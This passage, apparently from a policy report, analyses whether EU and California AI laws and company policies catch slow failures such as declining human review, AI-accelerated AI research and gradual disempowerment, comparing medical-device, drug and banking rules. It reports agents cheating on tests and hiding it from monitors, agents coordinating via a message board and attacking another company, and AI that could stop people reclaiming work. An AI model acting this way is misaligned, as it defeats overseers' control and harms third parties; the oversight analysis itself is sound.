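The last pattern is central to *Gradual Disempowerment*. When firms and governments can get work done without people, strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey lose their force. Expectations can speed this up. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer train for it, which gives employers more reason to automate it.

Labour's share of income is a natural indicator because it roughly measures how much of the economy's output has to be paid for human work. It can fall while everyone gets richer. If total income grows by 5% a year and pay by 3%, a labour share of 50% drops to about 41% in ten years, although pay has risen by a third. This would be relative disempowerment, but it would look like success in ordinary wage and growth figures.

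Kulveit and colleagues describe the US labour share as stable at around 60% for over a century, but many economists find that it has declined since about 2000. Estimates of the decline's size depend on the measure used.

That decline doesn't prove that AI is replacing people. Economists were already debating it in the early 2010s, before modern chatbots existed, and the possible causes they proposed included foreign trade, weaker unions and the growing power of large firms. A boom in profits from selling AI chips would also lower labour's share, even if no worker had lost a job to AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest more direct measures, such as AI's own share of economic output, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions they make. These would be better evidence, but somebody would first have to decide what counts as a decision made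 by AI.

### The patterns against the five tests

A report is due only if there is an event, a listed harm, a causal link to AI, and a company that has a duty to report and knows about the incident. The table shows how these tests apply to the patterns under EU and California rules.

| Pattern | Event? | Listed harm? | Caused by AI? | Company with a duty? | Does it know? | When would a trigger fire? |
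|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more of AI development | No | No | Partly; the company chooses to delegate | Yes, the developer | Yes, if it measures the share | Late, after an accident or a serious deception |
| People review less of what agents do | No | Not until an unreviewed action does harm | Disputed; users choose their settings | Often only the model's developer | Partly, from usage data | Late |
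| Cheating spreads among agents | Yes, many small ones | Rarely | Yes | Unclear if several companies' agents work together | Only if it monitors them | Late, or possibly earlier under California's deception clause |
| Users hand over their judgement | No | Only if it leads to serious illness or death | Very hard to show for one person | Yes, in principle | Only from studies of many conversations | Usually never |
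| Institutions need people less | No | No | One cause among several | No | Nobody has the task of finding out | Never |

AI's growing role in its own development would cross no incident-reporting trigger. Anthropic has published a figure for AI's share of this work, but under the incident rules it would have nothing to report even if the share reached 100%, because a share is neither an event nor a harm. The gap is therefore not caused by a lack of information, which most discussion of AI incidents assumes is the problem.

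Cheating comes closest to meeting a trigger early, because each instance has a time, a place and an AI system that did it. California's deception clause might cover cheating that agents hid from their developer's monitors. A rise from 2% to 40% in the share of agents that cheat on programming tests would be alarming, but a developer could plausibly say that no single case showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

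Handing over judgement to a chatbot can end in a reportable harm, such as serious mental illness or suicide. A report would then describe the illness or death, but leave out the far larger number of people who are well but have let a chatbot make decisions they used to make themselves. Their loss is not on any of the lists, so it would be unreportable even if a company could prove it.

A gradual fall in institutions' need for people would cross no trigger. Suppose ten thousand employers each lawfully replace a few staff with AI and get good results. No employer has had an incident, no single AI developer caused all the replacements, and a government that collects the labour statistics has no company to ask for a report. Lower thresholds, aggregation and near-miss reporting would not help, because they all depend on some kind of incident.

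### How late is late?

For the patterns that end in harm, the delay depends on how rare the harm is and how fast people's exposure to it grows. Suppose 1 in 100,000 irreversible, unreviewed actions by AI agents causes a reportable harm, and agents take 1,000 such actions in the first month, with the number doubling every month.

| End of month | Actions that month | Actions so far | Chance of no reportable harm yet |
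|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 15,000 | 86% |
| 6 | 32,000 | 63,000 | 53% |
| 8 | 128,000 | 255,000 | 8% |

After six months, an authority that relies on incident reports has probably received none, although agents are taking 32 times as many dangerous actions as at the start. Two months later it has probably received several. The problem would seem sudden to the authority even though it had been growing steadily, and by then many businesses might have reorganised their work around unreviewed agents.

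A late report is still useful when people can recover. Reports under the EU's Code of Practice should include a root-cause analysis, and a good one would trace a death or a destroyed database back to the decline in review. Late reports are useless in Christiano's and Kasirzadeh's worst cases, where nobody recovers from the first event large enough to report. How much a society should rely on late triggers therefore depends on whether smaller failures come first. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 suggest that they often do, at least for agents that break rules. The slow loss of people's influence over institutions has no comparable record of smaller failures.

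### The case that this is only delegation

Sceptics answer much of this by saying that people choose to delegate because it is useful, and that they can stop. A manager who no longer reads every invoice has not lost control of the company. On this view, a law that made businesses report every drop in human review would mostly produce reports of people learning to use a good tool.

The data on programming agents support the sceptics. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew the subject well, so the people who delegated most were often the best able to judge the result.

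Other findings from the autonomy study fit this picture. About 73% of agents' actions appeared to have a human involved and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, according to the news digest MarketNews. Anthropic also concluded that people give its models less freedom than the models could handle, which one wouldn't expect if users were becoming helplessly dependent. But Anthropic sells the agents it is studying, and much more capable models have been released since these figures were collected. Even 0.8% amounts to 8,000 of every million actions.

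*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a more theoretical objection, that both Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption does need defending, because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and stable governments, which a society that was falling apart would struggle to provide. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which society breaks down, than for relative disempowerment, in which the economy is thriving.

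The claim that people choose to delegate is strongest when one person decides whether to use one tool. It is weaker under competition. If hospitals that keep careful human review lose their contracts because they cost more, the remaining hospitals have each chosen to delegate, but patients can no longer choose a hospital with careful review. The claim hardly applies to cheating among agents, since no user asked them to cheat.

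The claim about reversibility conflates actions that someone can undo with arrangements that people can reverse by going back to working without AI. Nearly every action an agent takes could be easy to undo while the arrangement becomes permanent, because the people who knew how to do the work have left. Christiano made the extreme version of this point in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems could prevent them from trying.

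As of late 2026, the sceptics have the stronger case on programming agents, where the evidence suggests that skilled people are supervising in a different way. They are less convincing about institutions, where nobody chooses the overall result and nobody has shown how to reverse it.

### Evidence that would settle it

The share of proposals that people review does not show whether they have delegated sensibly or lost control. In the hypothetical hospital, doctors review 5% of the AI system's proposals by the fourth year. They may have learned which proposals are risky and review only those, or they may be glancing at a few at random.

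The hospital could check whether its doctors are still in control by secretly inserting 100 dangerous proposals, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching patients. Doctors who picked 5% of proposals at random would look at about five of the planted ones. Catching 80 would therefore show that they know where to look and are still in control, while catching three would show that the review is a formality. Repeating the test each year would show whether control was slipping before a patient died. The same method would work for programmers who approve an agent's actions automatically and occasionally interrupt it. Their 9% interruption rate is encouraging, but nobody knows how many harmful actions they let through.

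This test follows how safety engineers think about control. In the approach that Barrett and colleagues adapt for AI, control means keeping a whole system within set limits, which it can leave even when every part works as designed. Control therefore requires people to notice when the system is leaving its limits and be able to bring it back, but it doesn't require a high review rate.

An organisation can test whether it could take back work delegated to an AI system by switching the system off for a while. If a hospital needs one day to return to normal service without the system in the first year and six weeks in the fourth, delegation is becoming harder to reverse, whatever the staff believe. A short test may make the hospital look better prepared than it is, because experienced doctors can cope for a week using skills that their younger colleagues never learned.

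We can tell whether people still have a choice by looking at what happens to those who decline to delegate. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, firms with strict human oversight will lose business and disappear. If such firms survive in reasonable numbers, perhaps by charging more to customers who value human judgement, the sceptics' account fits better. For individual users, researchers could ask people several months later whether they still agree with decisions that a chatbot helped them make. Ratings given straight after the conversation can't replace this, because users in Sharma and colleagues' study rated the worrying conversations highly.

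None of these tests works well for a whole country. No government can switch off its economy's AI for a week, and there is no second economy without AI to compare it with. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work, and that tend to be less accountable to those citizens. It would be similar evidence if governments became less responsive as AI profits replaced wages in their tax base, but this would take years to collect. The comparison may also understate the danger, because AI, unlike oil, could do the work of civil servants and soldiers.

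## Do other duties in the same laws catch slow failures?

One can argue that legislators designed incident triggers well, even though the triggers miss most gradual failures, because incident reporting is meant to work as an alarm. Officials who receive a report must decide within days whether to investigate or warn other companies, so they need a small number of reports about things that have definitely happened. Assessing a figure that has been getting worse for two years takes longer, because someone has to choose a measure, establish a baseline and rule out innocent explanations. An office that received both kinds of report through one channel could easily overlook the urgent ones. On this view, legislators should leave slow change to monitoring, risk assessments and periodic reports, which the EU and California already require.

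This division of labour is sensible, and it would answer much of the criticism of incident triggers if the other duties caught slow failures. For that to happen, someone has to measure the right thing, and someone with a reason to care has to see the result. A bad result must also oblige someone to act, because a decline can continue after it is reported.

### Monitoring high-risk systems after sale

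Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. The aim is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. In the earlier example of a hiring system whose bias against women grows every month, the provider could hardly monitor the system properly without comparing men's and women's pass rates.

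The provider writes the plan and so chooses what to measure, but it may not have all the data. A hospital can find out how many of an AI system's proposals its doctors review, but the provider may not know, and Article 72 does not itself require the hospital to keep count. The results stay in the provider's files. A regulator can ask for them, but the provider doesn't have to submit them by any fixed date.

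Bad results do create duties under the EU AI Act. Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the provider learns that the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also inform the regulator. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system and give warning on similar grounds. These duties apply without an incident or an identified victim, so the hiring system's provider might have to contact the regulator before the bias reached the "large scale" in the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73. But the provider could argue in the early months that the risk was within acceptable limits.

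These articles are probably the EU's best means of catching slow failures of individual products. But they depend on the postponed high-risk rules, which exempt many older systems. They also apply to one system at a time and mainly concern whether it complies. The hospital could argue that it had met its own oversight duty by assigning competent doctors to the system, even if those doctors now approved nearly everything without reading it.

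### Risk tiers and model reports

The Code of Practice asks more of companies that build general-purpose models. Loss of control is one of four risks that every company following the Code must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the procedure:

1. The company defines measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached.
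2. It estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far.
3. After release, it monitors the model, for example through user feedback or analysis of logs that protects users' privacy.
4. If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, the company must deal with it before going further. It may have to add safeguards or withdraw the model.
5. It explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a Model Report, which it must keep up to date.

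A tier works as a tolerance, and the fourth step makes it forward-looking. Suppose a company sets its next loss-of-control tier at a model that completes 60% of a set of AI research tasks without help, and its models score 30%, 38% and 46% in three successive half-yearly reports. At that pace they will reach the tier in under eleven months, and the company could hardly call reaching it unforeseeable. If it had set the tier at 90%, its models would take almost three years to get there at the same pace.

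Companies must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include near misses and material changes in how people use the model. A gradual move to unreviewed use could therefore require a company to write to the AI Office even if no incident has occurred. This duty is the closest thing to a trend trigger in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office sees the full report, except for anything national-security law requires the company to remove.

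A company must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. But it can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. This exemption covers a model that stays the same while its users stop checking it. The company would then have to update the report only if it judged that the change in use had undermined its safety case. The tiers have a similar weakness, because they describe models and need not include any measure of how much work people have handed over. A company ordinarily needs no Model Report for a model it keeps for its own use, however capable the model is.

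The AI Office also needs people with time to compare the reports. When the Commission published the safety chapter in 2025, the experts who had led its drafting warned that the office's staff faced constant urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. Without one, several companies could report the same worrying change and nobody might compare their reports.

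### California's frameworks and summaries

Under SB 53 (section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code), a large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes its risk thresholds, its safeguards and how it manages risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must follow this framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days of making it.

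A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. These reports are due only at release, so a model can improve inside the company for eight months without appearing in one.

The remaining duty covers that period by requiring large developers to send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. It is the only one of the three that produces regular reports to the state. Because the duty applies to "any assessment", a company that assesses the risk once a year may have nothing new to summarise in the other three quarters. SB 53 also doesn't require any particular figure, so Cal OES may be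 unable to compare one summary with the next.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits all three duties. Because it requires harm from "a single incident", a framework could ignore the slow loss of people's influence over institutions and still be complete. A worsening trend obliges a developer to act only if its own framework says so. SB 53 makes such promises enforceable, which is valuable but also gives companies a reason to promise little. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. One reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary, objected that this rule encourages companies to say less. The objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, but less for reports the law requires.

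In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this design as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them choose their methods and disclose the evidence, which public bodies then check. This is a good reason not to write fixed measures into law too early. But California has developed the checking least, and Singer and colleagues call for stronger evaluation and for a response to AI that automates AI research.

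| Duty | Who picks the measure? | Who sees the result? | Does a worsening trend oblige anyone to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: monitoring under Article 72 | The provider | The provider, and regulators on request | Yes, once the system stops complying or poses a risk |
| EU: Code's tiers and Model Reports | The company | The AI Office | Yes, if the company judges the risk unacceptable or soon to be so |
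| California: published framework | The developer | The public, with redactions | Only if the framework says so |
| California: release report | The developer | The public, with redactions | No |
| California: internal-use summary | The developer | Cal OES | No |

### Anthropic's report and METR's correction

The best test so far of periodic reporting on a slow change comes from a company's own policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing risk reports and sets rules for outside review. The reports appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

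The policy also contains a threshold for the acceleration of AI research. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause. This is a trend trigger, with the earlier rate as its baseline and twice that rate as its tolerance.

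In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that exceeding 2 overall seemed "plausible". METR, the outside evaluator, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

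In May, METR (2026) also criticised the previous risk report, from February, judging that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other objections, METR said that a staff survey had too small a sample and that one argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration.

METR then got much closer access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. On 5 November METR published estimates of how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

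| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of an index that combines many benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

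METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Most of these figures describe October, so they aren't enough to show that the August report was wrong when Anthropic wrote it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is stronger evidence, as it covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

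Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

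The process worked in an important respect, because it brought a gradual change to public attention without an accident to trigger it. An independent reader also corrected an overly reassuring statement. Public data alone would have been much less useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could read the public models alone as showing a single jump and no lasting change. Adding Anthropic's internal models made that reading much harder to defend.

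It also showed how a tolerance can fail even when a company measures the right thing. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so whether Anthropic had reached the limit in August depends on what a company must do when it is unsure. Anthropic was just under the limit if a company must act only when its best estimate exceeds 2, but had already reached it if a company must act once it can't rule out a factor of 2. A company that wants to avoid the consequences has a reason to prefer the first reading.

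The company being measured can also revise the threshold when it chooses. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Revising a poor measure is sensible, but readers can no longer compare the two reports directly.

Fixed reporting dates also become less adequate as progress speeds up. If the pace doubles, developers make as much progress in the six months between reports as they used to make in a year. METR's correction came 83 days after the August report. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in that time as it once made in 166 days.

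Anthropic justified its redactions of METR's evidence by saying that the material could help other developers speed up their AI research. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing the material could add to the risk that it is trying to manage. But the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. A regulator that could read the evidence in confidence would reduce this problem without giving the material to competitors.

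### Did any law require this?

No AI law required Anthropic to measure the acceleration, publish the result or let METR examine it. SB 53 may have required the company to send Cal OES a summary of its August assessment, if the assessment covered catastrophic risk from internal use, but the law didn't require a figure for the speed of research. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it sets no minimum level of access for them. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

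It is doubtful whether SB 53 would enforce Anthropic's threshold. The company has a separate "frontier compliance framework" for meeting legal requirements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility. If the compliance framework is what counts under SB 53, Anthropic could ignore the threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking its promises under that law.

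The rule against misleading statements probably wouldn't help either. The August wording left out an important doubt, but Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, so the company could argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

In the EU, a Model Report must describe how a company has used the model to develop other models, and how it plans to use AI in further development over the next six months. The AI Office might therefore learn about part of this trend, but the Code does not require companies to report how much faster the research has become. It also would not normally require a Model Report for the unreleased "Model 2", which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as apparently more powerful than Anthropic's best released model.

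The Code protects outside evaluators better in one respect. A company normally can't delay publication of their findings about a released model by more than 30 business days. By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of its risk report. It neither vetoed nor redacted the review, which is to its credit, but a company with that power has the most reason to use it when the findings are worst.

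Anthropic's eventual declaration appeared in its legally required filing for a stock-market listing. US securities law makes companies describe material risks to investors in such filings, so the nearest thing to a legal duty to disclose the acceleration came from a law that protects shareholders.

### The assessments OpenAI promised

Self-chosen rules can still be useful if a company follows them. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own rules and had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI's framework, published in May, committed it to assessing each new model for four risks, including loss of control, and assigning the model to one of three tiers for each risk. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6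 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had published assessments under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. OpenAI disclosed that it had given Astra the older policy's highest rating for cyber risk, but according to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment of loss of control.

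The missing tiers are a serious problem for OpenAI's defence. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework and to summarise the results of assessments made under it. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it should have summarised them. If it never assigned them, it needs to explain how it followed the framework. Only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty.

The omission also left the public without three comparable ratings for loss of control during a summer in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Even those ratings would have shown a trend only crudely, because a model could become steadily harder to control while staying in the same tier.

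California's first yearly summary, due in January 2027, is unlikely to fill the gap. According to the State of California's list of agency reports, the summary covers critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so it doesn't have to include anything from the internal-use summaries. It may also leave out the attack on Hugging Face, which Cal OES decided was not reportable. A legislator who read only this summary could reasonably conclude that there were few safety incidents in 2026.

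## How do other industries report slow change?

None of the AI laws described so far makes a rising rate of minor failures reportable in itself. EU law has required medical-device manufacturers to report such rises since May 2021. Financial firms in the EU have to add up small IT failures that share a cause, and medicines regulators look for patterns in a shared database of suspected side effects. A legal duty to report slow change is therefore possible, though there is less evidence on how well these duties work.

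### Minor incidents with medical devices

Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to report when non-serious incidents or expected side effects become more frequent or more severe. The increase must be statistically significant, meaning too large to be a likely result of chance. Manufacturers measure it against the frequency or severity they could foresee over a set period, as stated in the device's technical documentation.

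A significant increase is reportable only if it could change the balance between the device's benefits and its risks, and if those risks are or may become unacceptable. For example, a sharp rise in mild rashes from a patch that prevents heart attacks might never be reportable. Regulators who receive a report may make their own assessment and order the manufacturer to act.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which all EU member states have representatives, explains the duty in its draft guidance *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025). One example is a rise in skin irritation across several clinics. Another is an increase in severity, where a device that used to cause mild eye irritation now scratches the cornea. The guidance says manufacturers should count events worldwide, because one country may have too few to show a trend, and should finish a preliminary analysis before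 they report. Article 88 sets no deadline in days, so a manufacturer has time to rule out a false alarm but can also take too long.

Suppose a manufacturer expects its patches to cause 100 mild rashes a quarter and sets its reporting threshold at 130, a count that chance alone would rarely produce. If rashes increase by 5% a quarter, the count passes 130 in the sixth quarter. But if the manufacturer reported only when a quarter's count was more than 30% above that of the same quarter a year earlier, it would never report, because the increase would always be about 22%. A fixed figure in the technical documentation prevents this, provided the manufacturer doesn't keep raising it.

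The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and the observation period. It must specify both in its monitoring plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient method after seeing the data.

New kinds of failure are a bigger problem because they have no expected rate. Under the draft guidance, the manufacturer must analyse a new kind of incident, add it to its risk documents and estimate how often it should occur before looking for a trend. This delay would matter for AI, where some of the most worrying behaviour is new. When OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for each other in May 2026, the company had no normal rate for comparison.

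A separate regulation for diagnostic tests, such as blood tests, goes further. According to MDCG's summary, a manufacturer must report a significant increase in expected wrong results compared with the test's stated performance. This part of the duty doesn't depend on showing that the errors may harm anyone. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act, by contrast, a fall below stated accuracy is a malfunction, which is reportable only if it leads to serious harm.

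If the AI system in the hypothetical hospital is a medical device, Article 88 already applies to it. A growing number of bad proposals that cause minor harm could then be reportable. The fall in the share of proposals that doctors review would not be reportable, because a doctor who approves a good proposal without reading it hasn't caused an incident.

### Do the device rules work?

The available figures mostly cover serious incidents. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, cites European Commission data in which reports of serious incidents rose by 20% while corrective actions rose by only 1%. The association concludes that more reporting does not automatically lead to safer products. The Swiss regulator, Swissmedic, saw a similar gap in 2025. It received 7,134 reports of serious incidents, 13% more than the year before, but the number of safety measures it monitored fell by 16%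 to 551.

These numbers are weak evidence against trend reporting. Manufacturers may have reported more incidents because they knew the rules better. Swissmedic's device statistics also have no separate line for trend reports, so they can't show whether such reports lead to action.

Manufacturers can report a trend only if they collect the data that reveals it. In 2025 Swissmedic reviewed manufacturers' monitoring documents for higher-risk devices, under Swiss rules that follow the EU's, and found shortcomings in most cases. It required all the manufacturers to set up appropriate monitoring. Unless a regulator checks, a company can fail to report a trend because it never collected the data.

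The European Commission has proposed letting manufacturers submit fewer periodic safety reports and take 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. The UK Government expects the EU to adopt the proposal in the second quarter of 2027, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum*.

### Side effects that no single doctor can see

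Under Article 88 the company looks for trends, whereas medicines regulators also look for them themselves. The European Medicines Agency's *2024 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* describes the European database of suspected adverse drug reactions, which the agency and national regulators use to monitor every authorised medicine in the EU. Doctors and patients can report a reaction they merely suspect, and the report counts without proof that the medicine caused the illness.

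Pooling matters most when a drug makes a common illness slightly more common. Suppose 1% of patients of a certain age have a heart attack each year, and a new drug raises this to 1.3%.

| Patients taking the drug | Heart attacks expected without the drug | Heart attacks expected with it | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one doctor) | 1 | 1.3 | about 1 |
| 2,000 (one hospital) | 20 | 26 | about 4 |
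| 200,000 (one country) | 2,000 | 2,600 | about 44 |

The doctor can't notice the difference, and the hospital could easily mistake it for bad luck, but it is unmistakable in the national figures. The same would be true of an AI system that slightly worsened care in every hospital that used it.

But a database of suspected side effects could still miss this drug. Heart attacks are common enough that few doctors would blame a new medicine for one. To find the link, someone has to compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, using trials or health records. Manufacturers' periodic safety reports can help because they combine the data from each reporting period.

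This problem would be worse with chatbots, because users tend to like the conversations most likely to distort their judgement. A complaints database would probably miss much of this harm, so researchers would need to sample conversations directly.

### Repeated failures at banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes financial firms report major IT incidents. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines "major". The incident must affect critical services and normally has to cross at least two of six thresholds, which include these:

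- It affects more than 100,000 clients, more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 10% of the firm's average daily transactions.
- It lasts more than 24 hours, or takes a critical service down for more than two hours.
- It appears in the media or leads to repeated complaints from different clients.

Using both a number and a percentage is sensible. A failure that affects 5% of a very large bank's clients can hurt more people than one that affects every client of a small bank.

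Smaller incidents count as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the test for a major incident. Firms must check for such groups every month, though the smallest firms are exempt. The European Commission's reason is that recurring incidents can reveal significant weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

Suppose a bank's payment app fails five times between January and June because of the same faulty update. Each failure lasts 25 minutes and affects a different 30,000 of the bank's two million clients. No single failure comes near a threshold. But the fourth brings the total to 120,000 clients, and the fifth brings the total downtime to 125 minutes. The bank has then crossed two thresholds and must report.

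If the same 30,000 clients lost access every time, the total affected would arguably still be 30,000, and the bank might have nothing to report. Yet each client would be worse off than in the first case. An AI rule that counted only the number of people affected would have the same weakness when harm falls repeatedly on a small group.

The words "apparent root cause" also make the rule easier to use, since a firm can group incidents before its engineers have proved what went wrong. The firm then reports them together under the European Union's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025). A European Union cybersecurity regulation (2024) uses the same six-month window but requires the incidents to meet a financial-loss test together.

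This rule adds failures together and is not triggered by a trend. A bank with one small failure every month could have to report even if its failures were becoming rarer. Failures that grew slowly but stayed below the joint thresholds would never count.

A monthly check might still have helped OpenAI, whose leaders did not know about the agents' message board when they handled the July outage. Under a rule like DORA's, somebody would have had to check whether the incidents had a common cause around the end of June. OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report anything, because the incidents had done little harm by then, but the right people might have learned about the message board two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

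DORA also treats some break-ins more strictly than California's SB 53 does. The European Commission wants malicious, unauthorised access to systems that support a firm's critical functions always to count as a major incident, even if it has caused no visible damage. A bank in Hugging Face's position would probably have had to report the attack. The duty would fall on the victim instead of the AI developer.

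The three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities published their first annual figures on major ICT-related incidents in June 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026), firms reported 3,383 incidents in 2025, or 0.18 per firm. That is manageable, at roughly one report a year for every five or six firms. Only 10% of the incidents related to cybersecurity, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents*, so a rule limited to attacks would have missed most of them.

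The data are not yet good enough to show a trend across the industry. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) points to inconsistent reporting practices across the EU, and the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs, 2026) expect the quality and comparability of the data to improve. If firms start to report more consistently in 2026, the number of reported incidents could rise without their systems becoming less reliable.

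### Limits set in advance

Some regulators use tolerances instead of counting incidents against a total. The Bank of England makes financial firms set impact tolerances, so each firm has to decide in advance how much disruption is too much. The US nuclear regulator uses performance indicators with graded thresholds, and oversight of a plant tightens step by step as its figures worsen.

Graded thresholds are useful when a measurement is uncertain. Anthropic's estimate of how much its AI research had sped up was just below its policy's single threshold, a factor of 2. If the policy had also required an outside review at a factor of 1.5, that estimate would have triggered one. The company would also have had less to gain from arguing about whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1, since crossing the next threshold would have added to the oversight instead of starting it.

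If firms set their own steps, they can still choose generous tolerances, as AI companies can with their risk tiers.

### What makes people report?

All of these systems depend on people being willing to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well. People report more openly if nobody will punish them, but a regulator that can't punish anyone has difficulty holding companies responsible.

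Aviation handles this with separate systems for mandatory and voluntary reports. Airlines must report certain accidents to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and other staff can also report problems voluntarily to a system run by NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes the names, and the FAA mostly can't use the reports to punish people. The NASA system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

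The US rail regulator copied this design and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies took part, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. A neutral operator therefore isn't enough to make most companies join, though the share of rail traffic covered is unclear from these figures because railroads differ greatly in size. Wei and Heim credit the FAA's success partly to involving the industry early, and they doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and guard technical details, would join as readily. Aviation's voluntary programmes also work with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

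Voluntary reports are good for discovering new problems but poor for measuring trends, because a rise may only mean that more people have heard of the reporting system. A count is much more useful when somebody knows what share of events it captures. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that FAA systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. If that share stays about the same, a rise in reports probably means more collisions.

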